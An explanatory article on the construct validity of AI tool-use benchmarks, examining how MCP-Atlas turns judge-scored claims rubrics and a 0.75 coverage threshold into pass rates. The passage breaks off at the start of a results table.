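# Construct validity of tool-use benchmarks scored by claims rubrics

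## What does it take for a test score to measure an ability?

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI model must solve using outside software, such as search engines, databases and maps. Those who run it report the share of tasks that a model passed, sometimes under a name like "tool-use competency". Whether that name is justified is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the ability it names. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety and intelligence, and they have argued about it since.

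Suppose a leaderboard lists a model at 80% for tool-use competency on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks. The score alone shows only that the model passed 800 of those tasks, on that occasion, under that benchmark's scoring rules. Most readers infer much more. They expect the model to pass about 80% of other tasks of the same kind, and they think it is good with tools in general, including in settings very unlike the benchmark. A company might even choose it over a rival at 74% to handle its invoices. Each of these steps needs evidence beyond the score, and evidence that supports one may be useless for another.

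### How a model uses tools

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can't look up today's exchange rate or count the rows in a database. It can, however, write a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside program. For example, a call might name a currency converter and give the inputs "400", "EUR" and "JPY". Other software then has to detect the request, run the converter and add the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

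That other software is the harness (some papers call it a "scaffold"). It also shows the model a list of the available tools at the start and sets limits, such as how many calls the model may make or how much of a long result comes back. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for how models find and call tools. If a mapping company runs a server that describes its tools in the MCP format, any harness that follows the standard can offer those tools to a model without special code for that company.

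A tool-use benchmark might include the task "Which of the city's three largest libraries opened first, and how far is it from the central station?" A model might search for the libraries, open a page on each to find the opening dates, and use a map tool to get the distance. If the search returns libraries in another city of the same name, the model has to recognize the error and search again. One way to score the task is to ignore the tool calls and grade the final answer against a claims rubric, a list of factual statements that a correct answer must contain (here, the name of the library and the distance). The grader is often another language model, called the judge, which checks whether the answer satisfies each claim. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks from Scale AI, is scored this way.

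The 80% therefore depends on the harness, servers, rubric and judge as well as the model, although the leaderboard lists only the model.

### What a construct is

Evaluators cannot observe tool-use competency directly, so they infer it from calls and answers. Testers call such an ability or trait a construct, and the classic account of how to justify the inference is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that was trying to settle what test publishers should investigate before publishing a test.

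Some tests need no construct. An employer who just wants to predict which applicants will do well only needs to correlate test scores with later job performance. A teacher who wants to know how many words on a fixed list a pupil can spell can test a fair sample of them. Cronbach and Meehl say construct validation is necessary when people accept no outside criterion or universe of test content as an entirely adequate definition of the quality being measured. Tool-use competency looks like such a case, because there is no complete list of tool-use tasks to sample from and no agreed criterion outside the benchmarks.

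Their worked example is a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that coefficient is all there is to report. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. In the example, X correlates .68 with an existing anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher on average than other groups. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which would be odd if it measured ambition. None of these results is decisive alone, but together they fit anxiety much better than they fit ambition.

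In Cronbach and Meehl's view, a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. To say what anxiety is, one states those laws, at least some of which must involve things that people can observe. They called the whole system a nomological network. A new construct occurs in few laws, so its meaning is vague. For tool-use competency, one might propose that a model with more of it recovers more often from an error message, or that its performance drops less when someone replaces familiar tools with unfamiliar ones. Predictions like these make it possible to test whether a benchmark measures the competency.

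The network also has to be public, since people may attach different networks to the same word. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that satisfies the second need not satisfy the first. Readers of a leaderboard could differ over "tool use" in the same way. One may mean that the model gets the right answer when tools are available, while another may mean that it picks suitable tools, fills in their inputs correctly and doesn't delete anything along the way. A rubric that grades only final answers gives much more direct evidence of tool use in the first sense.

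Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how valid a test is, rather than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", and they showed how one might bound that estimate. In their example, creativity is defined as something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the variance is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. The upper limit depends on the definition, though, and someone who counts knowledge as part of creativity would reject it.

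These terms were all about testing people. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The model corresponds to the test taker, its capability to the construct, the benchmark to the test, and the performance metric to the test score. Researchers' claims about the capability are inferences from that score, and it is these inferences that need validating.

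### Two threats to a score's meaning

In the 1950s, construct validity was considered one of several kinds of validity. Messick argued in 1989, and again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), that it includes the other kinds, because evidence about a test's content or predictions is evidence about what its scores mean. He also argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test, so one interpretation of a benchmark's scores can be valid while another is not.

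Messick named two major threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. If tool use includes booking, editing and deleting, a benchmark with only look-up questions underrepresents it. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct produces differences in scores. Messick thought both threats affected every assessment.

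Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A science exam written in dense prose is harder for poor readers, so their marks understate their knowledge of science. On a sight-reading test, a musician who already knows the piece gets too high a mark. In a tool-use benchmark, a server that times out during one model's run makes the tasks harder for reasons unrelated to the model. A task becomes easier if the model memorized the answer during training, because it no longer needs the tools.

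What counts as irrelevant is often less obvious, and Messick called the issue "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had defined to include it. Tool use raises the same problem. A model needs some chemistry to write a sensible query to a chemistry database, and one can treat that knowledge as a contaminant or as part of using the tool well. The benchmark's data can't settle the question, so its developers have to define the construct and defend their definition.

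### Kinds of evidence

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the standard American reference work on testing, produced jointly by professional associations in educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). The 2014 edition sorts the evidence about a score's meaning into five sources. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the appointment of the committee that is revising that edition.

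| Source of evidence | What testers examine | A matching question about a tool-use pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How well the items represent the domain | Do the tasks include the tools and actions that people have in mind when they speak of tool use? |
| Response processes | How test takers reach their answers, and how graders reach their marks | Did the model get its answer from the tools? Does the judge apply the rubric as written? |
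| Internal structure | How results on different items hang together | Do models that do well on one group of tasks do well on the others? |
| Relations to other variables | Agreement with measures of the same construct (convergent evidence) and divergence from measures of other constructs (discriminant evidence) | Does the ranking of models resemble the rankings from other tool-use tests more than the ranking from a mathematics test? |
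| Consequences | What happens when people use the scores | Do buyers who choose by the score end up with a model that does their work better? |

When a score depends only on final answers, it is particularly important to study the response process, meaning how the test-taker reached those answers. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test as one of the best informal ways to find out what their scores depend on. They cited a study of the Relative Movement Test, a Navy aptitude test, which turned out to involve two separate abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. The total score alone would not have revealed this. AI models are comparatively easy to watch because the harness can record every tool call.

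Consequences are the most disputed kind of validity evidence. The 2014 *Standards* count a bad outcome against the interpretation of a score only if it traces back to a fault such as the two that Messick described. Suppose a firm picks the model with the highest pass rate and the model then wrecks the firm's customer records. The outcome exposes a gap in what the score covers if the benchmark contained no tasks that change records, but it isn't evidence about the benchmark if the firm gave the model the wrong password file.

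### From a performance to a decision

A list of five kinds of evidence doesn't tell a tester which kind matters most. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, starts instead from the claim someone wants to make based on the score. The tester writes out the claim as a chain of inferences, with the assumptions each one needs, and then looks for the steps that are likely to fail. The usual inferences are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Here is how they apply to the model that scored 80%.

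**Scoring** turns what the model did into a mark. The assumption is that the score "adequately captures key aspects of performance", in the words of *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators. For a pass rate, this means that the rubric lists the right claims, the judge reads answers correctly and the threshold for passing is sensible. It also means that a pass reflects work with the tools, which a correct final answer doesn't guarantee.

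**Generalization** is the inference from the model's score on these 1,000 tasks to the average score it would get on all the tasks that could equally well have been in the benchmark. Kane calls that larger set the universe of generalization. *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, describes it for school exams as the range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included, given the syllabus. Benchmarks seldom have a syllabus, so the nearest equivalent is the other tasks that the same authors would have written for the same servers using the same method. Statistics can estimate how much the 80% would change by chance with a fresh set of such tasks or a second run of the old ones.

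**Extrapolation** is the larger step, from benchmark-like tasks to real-world tool use. An accountant's request may be vague, take all afternoon to complete and end with an irreversible payment. A large number of tasks doesn't support this step if they are all of one kind. The relevant evidence is how much of tool use the tasks cover, which kinds of failure lower the score and whether the score agrees with other measures of tool use. It also matters whether the result holds under a different harness and whether the model had seen the tasks or their answers before the test.

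**Decision** is the link from a belief about the ability to an action, such as using the model to process invoices. Even a perfect measure of the ability wouldn't determine the action, because the choice also depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Two models can both fail 20% of tasks, but a sensible firm will treat them differently if one reports that it couldn't find a figure and the other makes one up.

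Strong evidence for one link in the chain does not make up for weak evidence for another. Evidence that the 80% would recur on a thousand new look-up questions does not make the score any more informative about invoices. A chain that has been written out can still be missing a link. Messick examined an earlier example of Kane's, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, and noticed that none of its seven assumptions concerned how the test added up its marks. A total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, which may be the wrong rule for placing students. The same concern applies to any benchmark that averages over claims.

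### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently scores or rankings would recur if someone repeated the measurement under equally acceptable conditions. It's easy to mistake for validity, and a toy benchmark of ten tasks shows the difference.

Suppose the answers to all ten tasks were in a model's training text, and the model gets 10 out of 10 on every run without making a useful tool call. The score is perfectly reliable but almost useless as a measure of tool use. Now suppose the ten tasks are new and can only be solved with the tools, and they are given to a model that would pass 80% of such tasks in the long run. If the tasks are independent draws, the model will get six or fewer right about one time in eight, and all ten right about one time in nine. These tasks test tool use far better, but ten are too few to estimate the model's ability precisely.

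Adding more tasks or runs would fix the second benchmark but not the first. Messick's description of construct-irrelevant variance includes the phrase "excess reliable variance". "Reliable" here means that the contamination recurs every time, so repeating the test can't expose it. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high agreement among a test's items may lower its validity if the theory of the construct doesn't call for that agreement.

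### Must the ability exist?

The accounts so far treat validity as how well evidence supports an interpretation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), thought this made a simple idea complicated. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this definition, validity is a fact about the world, and evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid but isn't part of what makes it valid.

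The definition matters because a score can easily correlate with an ability it doesn't measure. Among primary-school children, height predicts vocabulary fairly well because both increase with age. But height doesn't measure vocabulary, because learning words doesn't make children taller. Benchmarks may have the same problem. Newer and larger models may do better on nearly everything, so two tests can rank models similarly even if they measure no particular ability in common.

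In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) uses the causal definition to question personality and anxiety scores for AI. A model may endorse the sentence "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes things like a persistent self, which nobody has shown that current models have. Good statistics on the questionnaire don't show that the score refers to anything. The case for tool use is stronger, since models do make tool calls and some make them better than others. But these differences may not come from a single attribute. "Tool-use competency" could be several separate skills: choosing a tool, filling in its inputs, making sense of a long result, and remembering the plan.

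If tool-use competency is a bundle of behaviours rather than a single ability, someone who follows Kane can still use the label as shorthand, provided that the claims made with it are modest and each step from score to claim has support. Cronbach and Meehl also accepted that a construct may begin as a summary of behaviours that go together, with a prediction that similar, untested behaviours will fit the same pattern. Borsboom and colleagues require more than a convenient summary. On their view, a pass rate might predict success with invoices very well and still not measure tool-use competency, because no such competency would exist.

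The views also require different work from benchmark developers. Under the argument-based approach, developers must state what the pass rate is supposed to mean and for which uses, then supply evidence for each step in that argument, starting with the weakest. Under the causal view, they must find out what makes the score rise and fall. They could train a model further on writing and correcting tool calls while keeping its factual knowledge as constant as possible, and see whether the pass rate rises. They could also add factual knowledge without changing the model's tool skills, in which case the pass rate should stay the same. A cruder check is to make the search tool return nonsense. If the pass rate on search tasks hardly drops, something other than the use of that tool was producing it.

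Psychologists can seldom experiment on people this freely, but Cronbach and Meehl did cite a case in which brain surgery impaired patients' performance on Porteus's maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued from this that his maze was the better measure of planfulness. Cronbach and Meehl counted such interventions among the ordinary methods of construct validation, so a supporter of either view could run the experiments on a tool-use benchmark. Supporters of the two views would disagree again if the results counted against the benchmark but the pass rate still predicted useful work. Kane's approach could still support using the score to choose a model, whereas on the causal view the score would be a good predictor that measures something else.

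## How is a claims-rubric pass rate computed?

A model's score on MCP-Atlas depends only on the text of its final answer. Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring procedure in *MCP-Atlas*. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. In May 2026 they published a revised version of the paper, with a new judge and newer models.

### Tasks and tools

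Human experts wrote the benchmark's 1,000 tasks. Each is a single request in everyday language, and the user doesn't answer questions from the model. The tasks draw on 36 MCP servers with 220 tools in total, including search engines, maps, financial data, a museum catalogue, code repositories, and office software such as Slack and Notion. The servers are real, so the model has to handle real error messages and data formats. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, the team loads fixed data into the servers that hold files, documents or databases so that the right answer stays the same between runs.

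Task writers followed a checklist. Each task had to have one correct answer that would not change over time, the prompt could not name a tool or a server, and the model had to be unable to answer from its training data alone. The last rule matters most for validity, because a model that can answer from training data doesn't need the tools. However, the rule may be hard to enforce. Scale's example of a typical task is to compare the IPO share prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google, which could easily appear in a model's training data.

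Reviewers checked the drafts for correctness and natural wording, and language models checked that the claims were complete and agreed with the tool outputs. Scale then published 500 tasks and kept the other 500 private so that developers can't train models on them.

For each task, the harness shows the model between 6 and 37 of the 220 tools, with a mean of 15.2. (The paper's first version gave 10 to 25, and the leaderboard page still does.) Solving the task takes 2 to 8 of them, and the rest are plausible distractors. Distractors often come from the same server as a required tool. The Google Maps server, for example, has one tool that computes distances between places and another that turns an address into coordinates, so a model that identifies the right server can still pick the wrong tool.

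Bandi and colleagues also want the limited, noisy set of tools to discourage models from trying every tool in turn. It probably does so only weakly, because the harness allows 100 calls per task, enough to try each of 15 tools six times, and wasted calls don't lower the score.

Each task also comes with a reference trajectory, a minimal worked solution that lists the tool calls with their inputs, outputs and dependencies. In about a third of the tasks the solution branches, meaning the result of one call determines which call comes next. The reference trajectory shows that the task can be solved and helps researchers work out where a model went wrong. The paper defines the score as S(Â, C*), where Â is the final answer and C* is the list of claims, so neither the reference trajectory, π*, nor the record of what the model did affects the score. A model can take the steps in another order,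 repeat a call, or try to call a tool that doesn't exist, and still pass if its final answer is good enough.

### From claims to a percentage

Each claim is a single statement that someone could check on its own. Tasks have 4.7 claims on average, but the number ranges from 1 to 23. In the May 2026 version, the judge is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The harness calls it once per claim, so an answer to a task with five claims goes through five separate judgements. Each time, the judge picks one of three labels: fulfilled (worth 1), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0). The rest is arithmetic. For a task with n claims, whose scores are s₁ to sₙ:

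- coverage = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- the task is a pass if coverage is at least 0.75, and otherwise a fail
- pass rate = number of passes / number of tasks

In Scale's example, a model scores 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the four claims of a task. Its coverage is 2/4, or 50%, so the model fails the task.

For one model, this procedure turns about 4,700 judgements into 1,000 pass-or-fail results, and then into one percentage. The pass rate ignores differences in coverage among passing answers and among failing ones, so an answer with a coverage of 0.75 counts the same as a perfect one, and an answer with 0.7 the same as a blank one. Scale has also published the mean coverage over all tasks, which keeps the partial credit, but it ranks models by pass rate.

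In the paper, the judge's instructions contain one claim and the model's final answer. The leaderboard page also lists the task prompt. The judge doesn't receive the tool calls or their results, so it can't distinguish a correct figure that the model read in a database from one it remembered or guessed. It also can't detect a wrong claim, because it treats the claim as true and marks the answer against it.

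The instructions also count numbers within 5% of each other as matching. If a claim gives a town's population as 45,000, an answer of 43,000 is correct, while 54,000, with two digits swapped, is not. The tolerance is sensible for a walking distance, which two map services may calculate slightly differently. It is harder to defend for a total from a company's own database, because the total has an exact value and a model that is 4% off has probably filtered the records wrongly or missed some.

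### A worked example

The leaderboard page and the paper by Bandi and colleagues present the same task in full. In it, a user researching how effective advertising is wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about ad controls. The user also wants the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those that began between 2015 and 2023. The prompt's only hint about where to find the campaign data is the phrase "our own online database".

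The harness offers 15 tools, and the reference trajectory uses three of them. It searches arXiv for Castleman's paper. It then searches for "advertising" in Notion, an online workspace for notes and databases, and queries the database it finds. The 12 distractors are three more Notion tools, four for Slack, two that read a store of saved facts called "memory", two that look up the owners of internet domains, and one that fetches web pages.

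The rubric has five claims. Scale published the marks of two models, GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Claim | GLM-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The title of Castleman's paper | 1 | 1 |
| The text of its abstract | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie with an engagement rate of 15% | 0 | 1 |
| They started on 24 June 2022, 20 September 2019 and 9 September 2017 | 0 | 1 |
| Their localities are National, International and International | 0 | 1 |
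| **Coverage** | 2/5 = 0.4 | 5/5 = 1 |
| **Result** | Fail | Pass |

GLM-4.5 found the paper and quoted the abstract. For the campaigns, it searched the memory store, which held only information about a construction company. It then reported that it couldn't find the data and suggested checking the advertising database directly. It never tried Notion, and this one mistake made it fail three claims, because all three depend on the same database. It got no credit for disclosing that the data was missing. An answer that invented a campaign with a plausible date would presumably also have scored zero on all three claims.

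GPT-5 found the database, but its full marks also depended on details the user hadn't asked for. The user had asked for one campaign, and GPT-5 presented the earliest of the three. It mentioned the tie, with the dates and localities of the other two campaigns, only in a note at the end. Without that note it would probably have failed, since even with half credit for each of the last three claims, coverage would have been 3.5/5, or 0.7. The user hadn't asked for the paper's title either, and GPT-5 gave it only in a list of sources.

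Reporting a tie is arguably part of using a database well, and a user would want to know about it. It is less clear why mentioning a title nobody requested should count towards tool-use competency. The two models differed mainly in whether they looked in the right place, so the result seems fair. But if both had found the database, the rubric could easily have scored a model that writes fuller answers above one that answers only what the user asked.

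### Why score the answer?

Bandi and colleagues chose not to compare each model's calls with the reference trajectory, because a task may have several good solutions and a model that takes a wrong turn and recovers has still done what the user wanted. In the advertising task, for example, a model might find the campaigns through a Notion tool that the reference solution doesn't use. If its calls were compared with the reference, it would lose marks despite a correct result.

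Another option was holistic judging, in which a language model reads the whole response and rates its quality. The objection is that length and style affect such ratings, so a terse correct answer and a wordy one may get different marks. Claims leave the judge less discretion, since each one is a specific fact with a known value, though Bandi and colleagues concede that wording can still matter in borderline cases. In the first version of the paper, they also said that claims avoid the cost of holistic judging, which is less convincing. Scoring 20 models took about 94,000 calls to the judge. One verdict per answer would have taken 20,000, although each call would have been longer.

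The most rigorous alternative is to write a program for each task that checks the result. The MCP benchmarks MCP-Universe (231 tasks), MCPMark (127) and Toolathlon (108) do this. Bandi and colleagues say these benchmarks are small because writing tasks and custom checkers by hand is laborious. A list of claims is quicker to write, which helped them reach 1,000 tasks. This seems to be their best practical argument, because more tasks make the score more precise. Their two examples of holistic judging, MCP-Bench and LiveMCPBench, have only 104 and 95 tasks, although they say that this method also makes large benchmarks possible.

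These reasons support the pass rate as a measure of whether users get the facts they asked for, more than as a measure of skill with tools. The team also uses the harness's records to calculate how many of a model's calls went to tools it needed, how often its inputs were valid, and how often it recovered straight after an error. Those figures are more direct evidence of that skill, but Scale treats them as internal diagnostics, and they don't affect the leaderboard. A model that needs 4 calls and one that needs 90 get the same mark for the same answer, which Bandi and colleagues list among the benchmark's limitations.

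### Scores so far

When Scale AI introduced MCP-Atlas in September 2025, GPT-5 passed 44.5% of the tasks, according to the company's later post announcing the public release. In the first version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 62.3%. As of 25 October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the leaderboard with 88.1%.

| Model | Developer | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
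| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 88.1% ± 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 87.2% ± 2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 85.8% ± 2.10 |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 84.5% ± 2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 84.2% ± 2.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 69.8% ± 2.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (lowest on the list) | Anthropic | 40.2% ± 3.00 |

In April 2026 Scale changed the judge and some of the harness's rules, then re-scored every model on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 62.3% to 69.8%. Muse Spark 1.1 scores 88.1% under the new rules, about 18 points higher, which is a fairer measure of progress than the 26 points between 88.1% and Claude Opus 4.5's old score.

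Scale ranks one model below another only when their margins of error don't overlap, so the first five models in the table share first place.

Still, people read the leaderboard as a ranking of tool use. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that the model topped two "tool use leaderboards", one of them MCP-Atlas. Meta also has a financial interest in Scale AI, which runs the test. *Life After Llama*, also in The Batch, noted that Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025. The stake doesn't show that anyone favoured Meta's models. Outsiders can rerun the 500 public tasks to check, but only Scale can run the other 500.

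## How do the number of claims and the 75% threshold shape the score?

MCP-Atlas applies the same coverage threshold of 0.75 to tasks with 1 to 23 claims. The threshold is stricter for some tasks than for others because coverage on a short list can take only a few values. Suppose for now that claims can't earn half marks. On a task with three claims, two correct ones give a coverage of 0.67, so a model needs all three to pass. On a task with four claims, it can miss one.

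The table gives the chance of passing for two hypothetical models, one that satisfies each claim with probability 0.8 and one that does so with probability 0.9. Success on each claim is independent of success on the others.

| Claims in the task | Claims needed to pass | Pass chance at 0.8 per claim | Pass chance at 0.9 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 92% |
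| 8 | 6 | 80% | 96% |

The first figure is 0.8³, or 0.51. With four claims, the weaker model has a 41% chance of getting all four (0.8⁴) and a 41% chance of getting exactly three (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2), which gives it an 82% chance of passing. So the weaker model passes four-claim tasks more often than the stronger model passes three-claim tasks.

All models are scored on the same lists of claims, so the number of claims doesn't directly favour any of them, but it does change their scores and the gaps between them. The two imaginary models are 22 points apart on three-claim tasks and 13 points apart on four-claim tasks. The effect on comparisons between groups of tasks is larger. If coding tasks tended to have three claims and map tasks four, coding would look harder even for a model that was equally good at both.

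How finely to split an answer into claims is partly a matter of taste. The advertising task described earlier has one claim for the start dates of three campaigns, but another author might have written three claims. Score differences from such choices are construct-irrelevant variance.

Half marks reduce the effect of claim count on the pass rate. A model can pass a three-claim task with two full marks and a half (2.5/3, or 0.83), and a four-claim task with two full marks and two halves. Suppose a model gets full marks on 70% of claims, half marks on 20% and nothing on 10%, which still averages 0.8 per claim. Its chances of passing tasks with 3, 4, 5 and 8 claims are 64%, 77%, 67% and 77%. The gap between the most and least favourable claim counts falls from 31 percentage points to 13. The real gap depends on how often the judge awards half marks.

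### Claims that stand or fall together

All of these figures are calculated as if claims were independent, but many aren't. If every claim in a task depends on finding one database, a model that finds it 80% of the time and always reads it correctly will pass 80% of the time, whether the task has three claims or eight.

Many lists fall in between. In the advertising task, two claims depend on finding a paper and three on finding a database, so a model passes only if it finds both. If it finds each source 80% of the time and makes no other mistakes, it passes 64% of the time, as it would on a task with two independent claims.

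Bandi and colleagues describe the claims as "disjoint, independently verifiable propositions", but claims that can be checked separately may still be true or false together. In one task from the public half of the benchmark, the user asks how many years passed between the registration of the website domain for AssaultCube, an open-source shooting game, and the creation of its code repository. The three claims are that the domain dates from 2006, that the repository dates from 2013, and that the difference is seven years. The third claim follows from the first two, so a model that gets one year wrong will usually lose two claims for one mistake.

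Testers call this local dependence. Two items are locally dependent if success on one predicts success on the other even among test takers of equal ability. The usual example is a reading test with several questions on each passage, since someone who misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. A group of items that share a prompt is called a testlet.

Five questions about one passage provide less evidence about a reader than five questions about five passages, so the main danger is that testers will overestimate how much evidence they have. *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests* (Sireci, Thissen and Wainer, 1991) examined two reading tests made up of four testlets and found that traditional calculations, which ignored the grouping, substantially overestimated the tests' reliability. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* describes one remedy, which is to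 combine the dependent items into a single item with several possible marks, though this loses some information.

MCP-Atlas does much the same by giving one result per task. Its margins of error are mostly two to three points, about what you would expect from 1,000 tasks. They would be less than half as wide if Scale had treated the 4,700 or so claims as separate pieces of evidence. So local dependence doesn't make the pass rate look more precise than it is.

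Dependence between items can also change what a test measures. *A Model Evaluation When Associations Exists Across Testlets* warns that it brings in unintended dimensions at the expense of the intended one. In a reading test, an unintended dimension might be familiarity with a passage's subject. This concern is weaker for MCP-Atlas, where the common factor is often whether the model found the right source, which is a central part of using tools. But the weight given to finding a source depends on how many of the rubric's claims happen to rely on it.

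### Trivial and decisive claims

Developers of a test with several parts must decide whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Scoring that allows this is called compensatory, while scoring that requires test takers to pass every part is called conjunctive. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, give the example of a student who scores 20 in geometry, where the pass mark is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. The student passes under compensatory scoring, because the six extra points in algebra make up for the six missing in geometry, but fails under conjunctive scoring.

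Zieky and Perie think compensation makes sense in many school subjects but not in a test of English for learners, where reading well shouldn't make up for being unable to speak. Compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable because a total draws on more questions than any one part, while under conjunctive scoring the least reliable part can decide the result.

Within a task, MCP-Atlas in principle lets the claims a model satisfies make up for those it misses, but the number of claims determines how much. A three-claim task comes close to requiring every claim, while a model can miss two claims out of eight and still pass.

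A rule that counts every claim equally can fail a model that answers the user's question and pass one that doesn't. In the AssaultCube task, a model that answers only "seven years" tells the user exactly what they asked for, but fails because it states only one of the three claims. In a hypothetical four-claim task, where three claims are facts the model must look up and the fourth is the conclusion the user wanted, a model that gets the facts right and the conclusion wrong has a coverage of 0.75 and passes.

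Trivial claims make a task easier to pass without making the work itself easier. One list in the public dataset, for a task about house prices after the Great Recession, includes the claim "The year after 2009 was 2010." Suppose an author adds a claim like that to a task with three substantive ones, and every model states it correctly. To reach the 75% threshold, a model now needs only two of the three substantive claims instead of all three. If it has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, its chance of passing rises from 51% to 90%.

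*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes equal weighting as the typical practice in rubrics for AI. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, annotators instead weight each rubric item by its importance to the task. The score is the average weighted share of items satisfied, with no pass mark. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model sets the weights by comparing criteria in pairs. Rubrics with these weights picked the preferred response in a pair up to 5.79% more accurately than rubrics with equal weights. This is only indirect evidence about MCP-Atlas, because it concerns preferences between responses rather than factual claims. The paper also cautions that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge needed to assess importance.

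*An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes another approach, from professional licensing, in which candidates need a sufficient total and must also show competence on one critical item or a small set. A benchmark could do the same by marking the claims that answer the user's question as critical and letting the others compensate for one another. In the AssaultCube task, only the seven-year difference would be critical, and the two dates could be optional. A single wrong mark on a critical claim would fail the whole task, which is the drawback Zieky and Perie describe for conjunctive scoring.

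### What would justify 0.75?

Educational testers call the choice of a pass mark "standard setting". According to *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), it is now widely accepted that the panels who set pass marks translate a policy decision about what is good enough into a point on the score scale, rather than search for a boundary that already exists. So 0.75 can't be wrong in the sense of missing a true value, but the people who chose it still need to give reasons for it.

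The 1999 edition of the *Standards*, which Cizek and colleagues quote, required test developers to document the rationale for a pass mark. It also called for marks that separate meaningfully different categories to be based, where feasible, on data relating test performance to relevant criteria. It warned that in some situations "the validity of test interpretations may hinge on the cut scores".

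Cizek and colleagues also use Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a passing score, which is the number that represents it. In the first version of their paper, Bandi and colleagues described a standard when they chose 0.75 as the point where a response "sufficiently addresses the prompt's core requirements", with tolerance for minor omissions. That aim is sensible, but 0.75 doesn't represent it well. An equally weighted average can't separate core requirements from minor ones, and a response to a three-claim task fails if it completely omits even one claim.

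Testers can check a pass threshold with the contrasting-groups method. Experts who know a set of students sort them, without using the test, into those who have mastered the material and those who haven't, and the testers then look for the score that best separates the two groups. For MCP-Atlas, people who need this kind of work done could read a few hundred answers, given the correct facts but not the coverage scores, and say which ones they would accept. If most answers became acceptable at around 0.75, whatever the number of claims, that would support the threshold. If people accepted terse answers with a coverage of 0.33 and rejected answers at 0.80 that got the main figure wrong, the problem would be the claims and their weights, and no threshold would fix it.

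The right threshold also depends on which mistakes are worse. Zieky and Perie note that a higher pass mark fails more people who deserve to pass, while a lower one passes more who deserve to fail. For airline pilots, the second error is clearly more harmful. The harm from each error also varies across tool-use tasks, but any single threshold applies the same standard to all of them. A user might forgive an answer about a museum visit that omits the opening year, but not a financial summary that omits one of four debts.

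A leaderboard may not need a threshold. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard considers whether a fallible standard is better than none separately for three uses of tests: diagnosing pupils' needs, certifying people and evaluating programmes. Ranking models is closest to evaluating programmes, since nobody is deciding whether to certify each answer, and mean coverage would rank the models without a pass mark. The best argument for keeping a threshold is that a half-right answer may be useless. Mean coverage gives a model with ten half-right answers the same credit as one with five perfect answers and five blanks, although many users would prefer the second. But this is a reason to set the threshold at the point where answers become useful, which a contrasting-groups study would try to find.

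### How much do the results change at other thresholds?

In the May 2026 version of the paper, Bandi and colleagues report pass rates for 20 models at thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. These are the figures for the seven highest-scoring models at 0.75 and the lowest-scoring one.

| Model | Passes at 0.50 | Passes at 0.75 | Passes at 0.90 | Drop from 0.50 to 0.90 |
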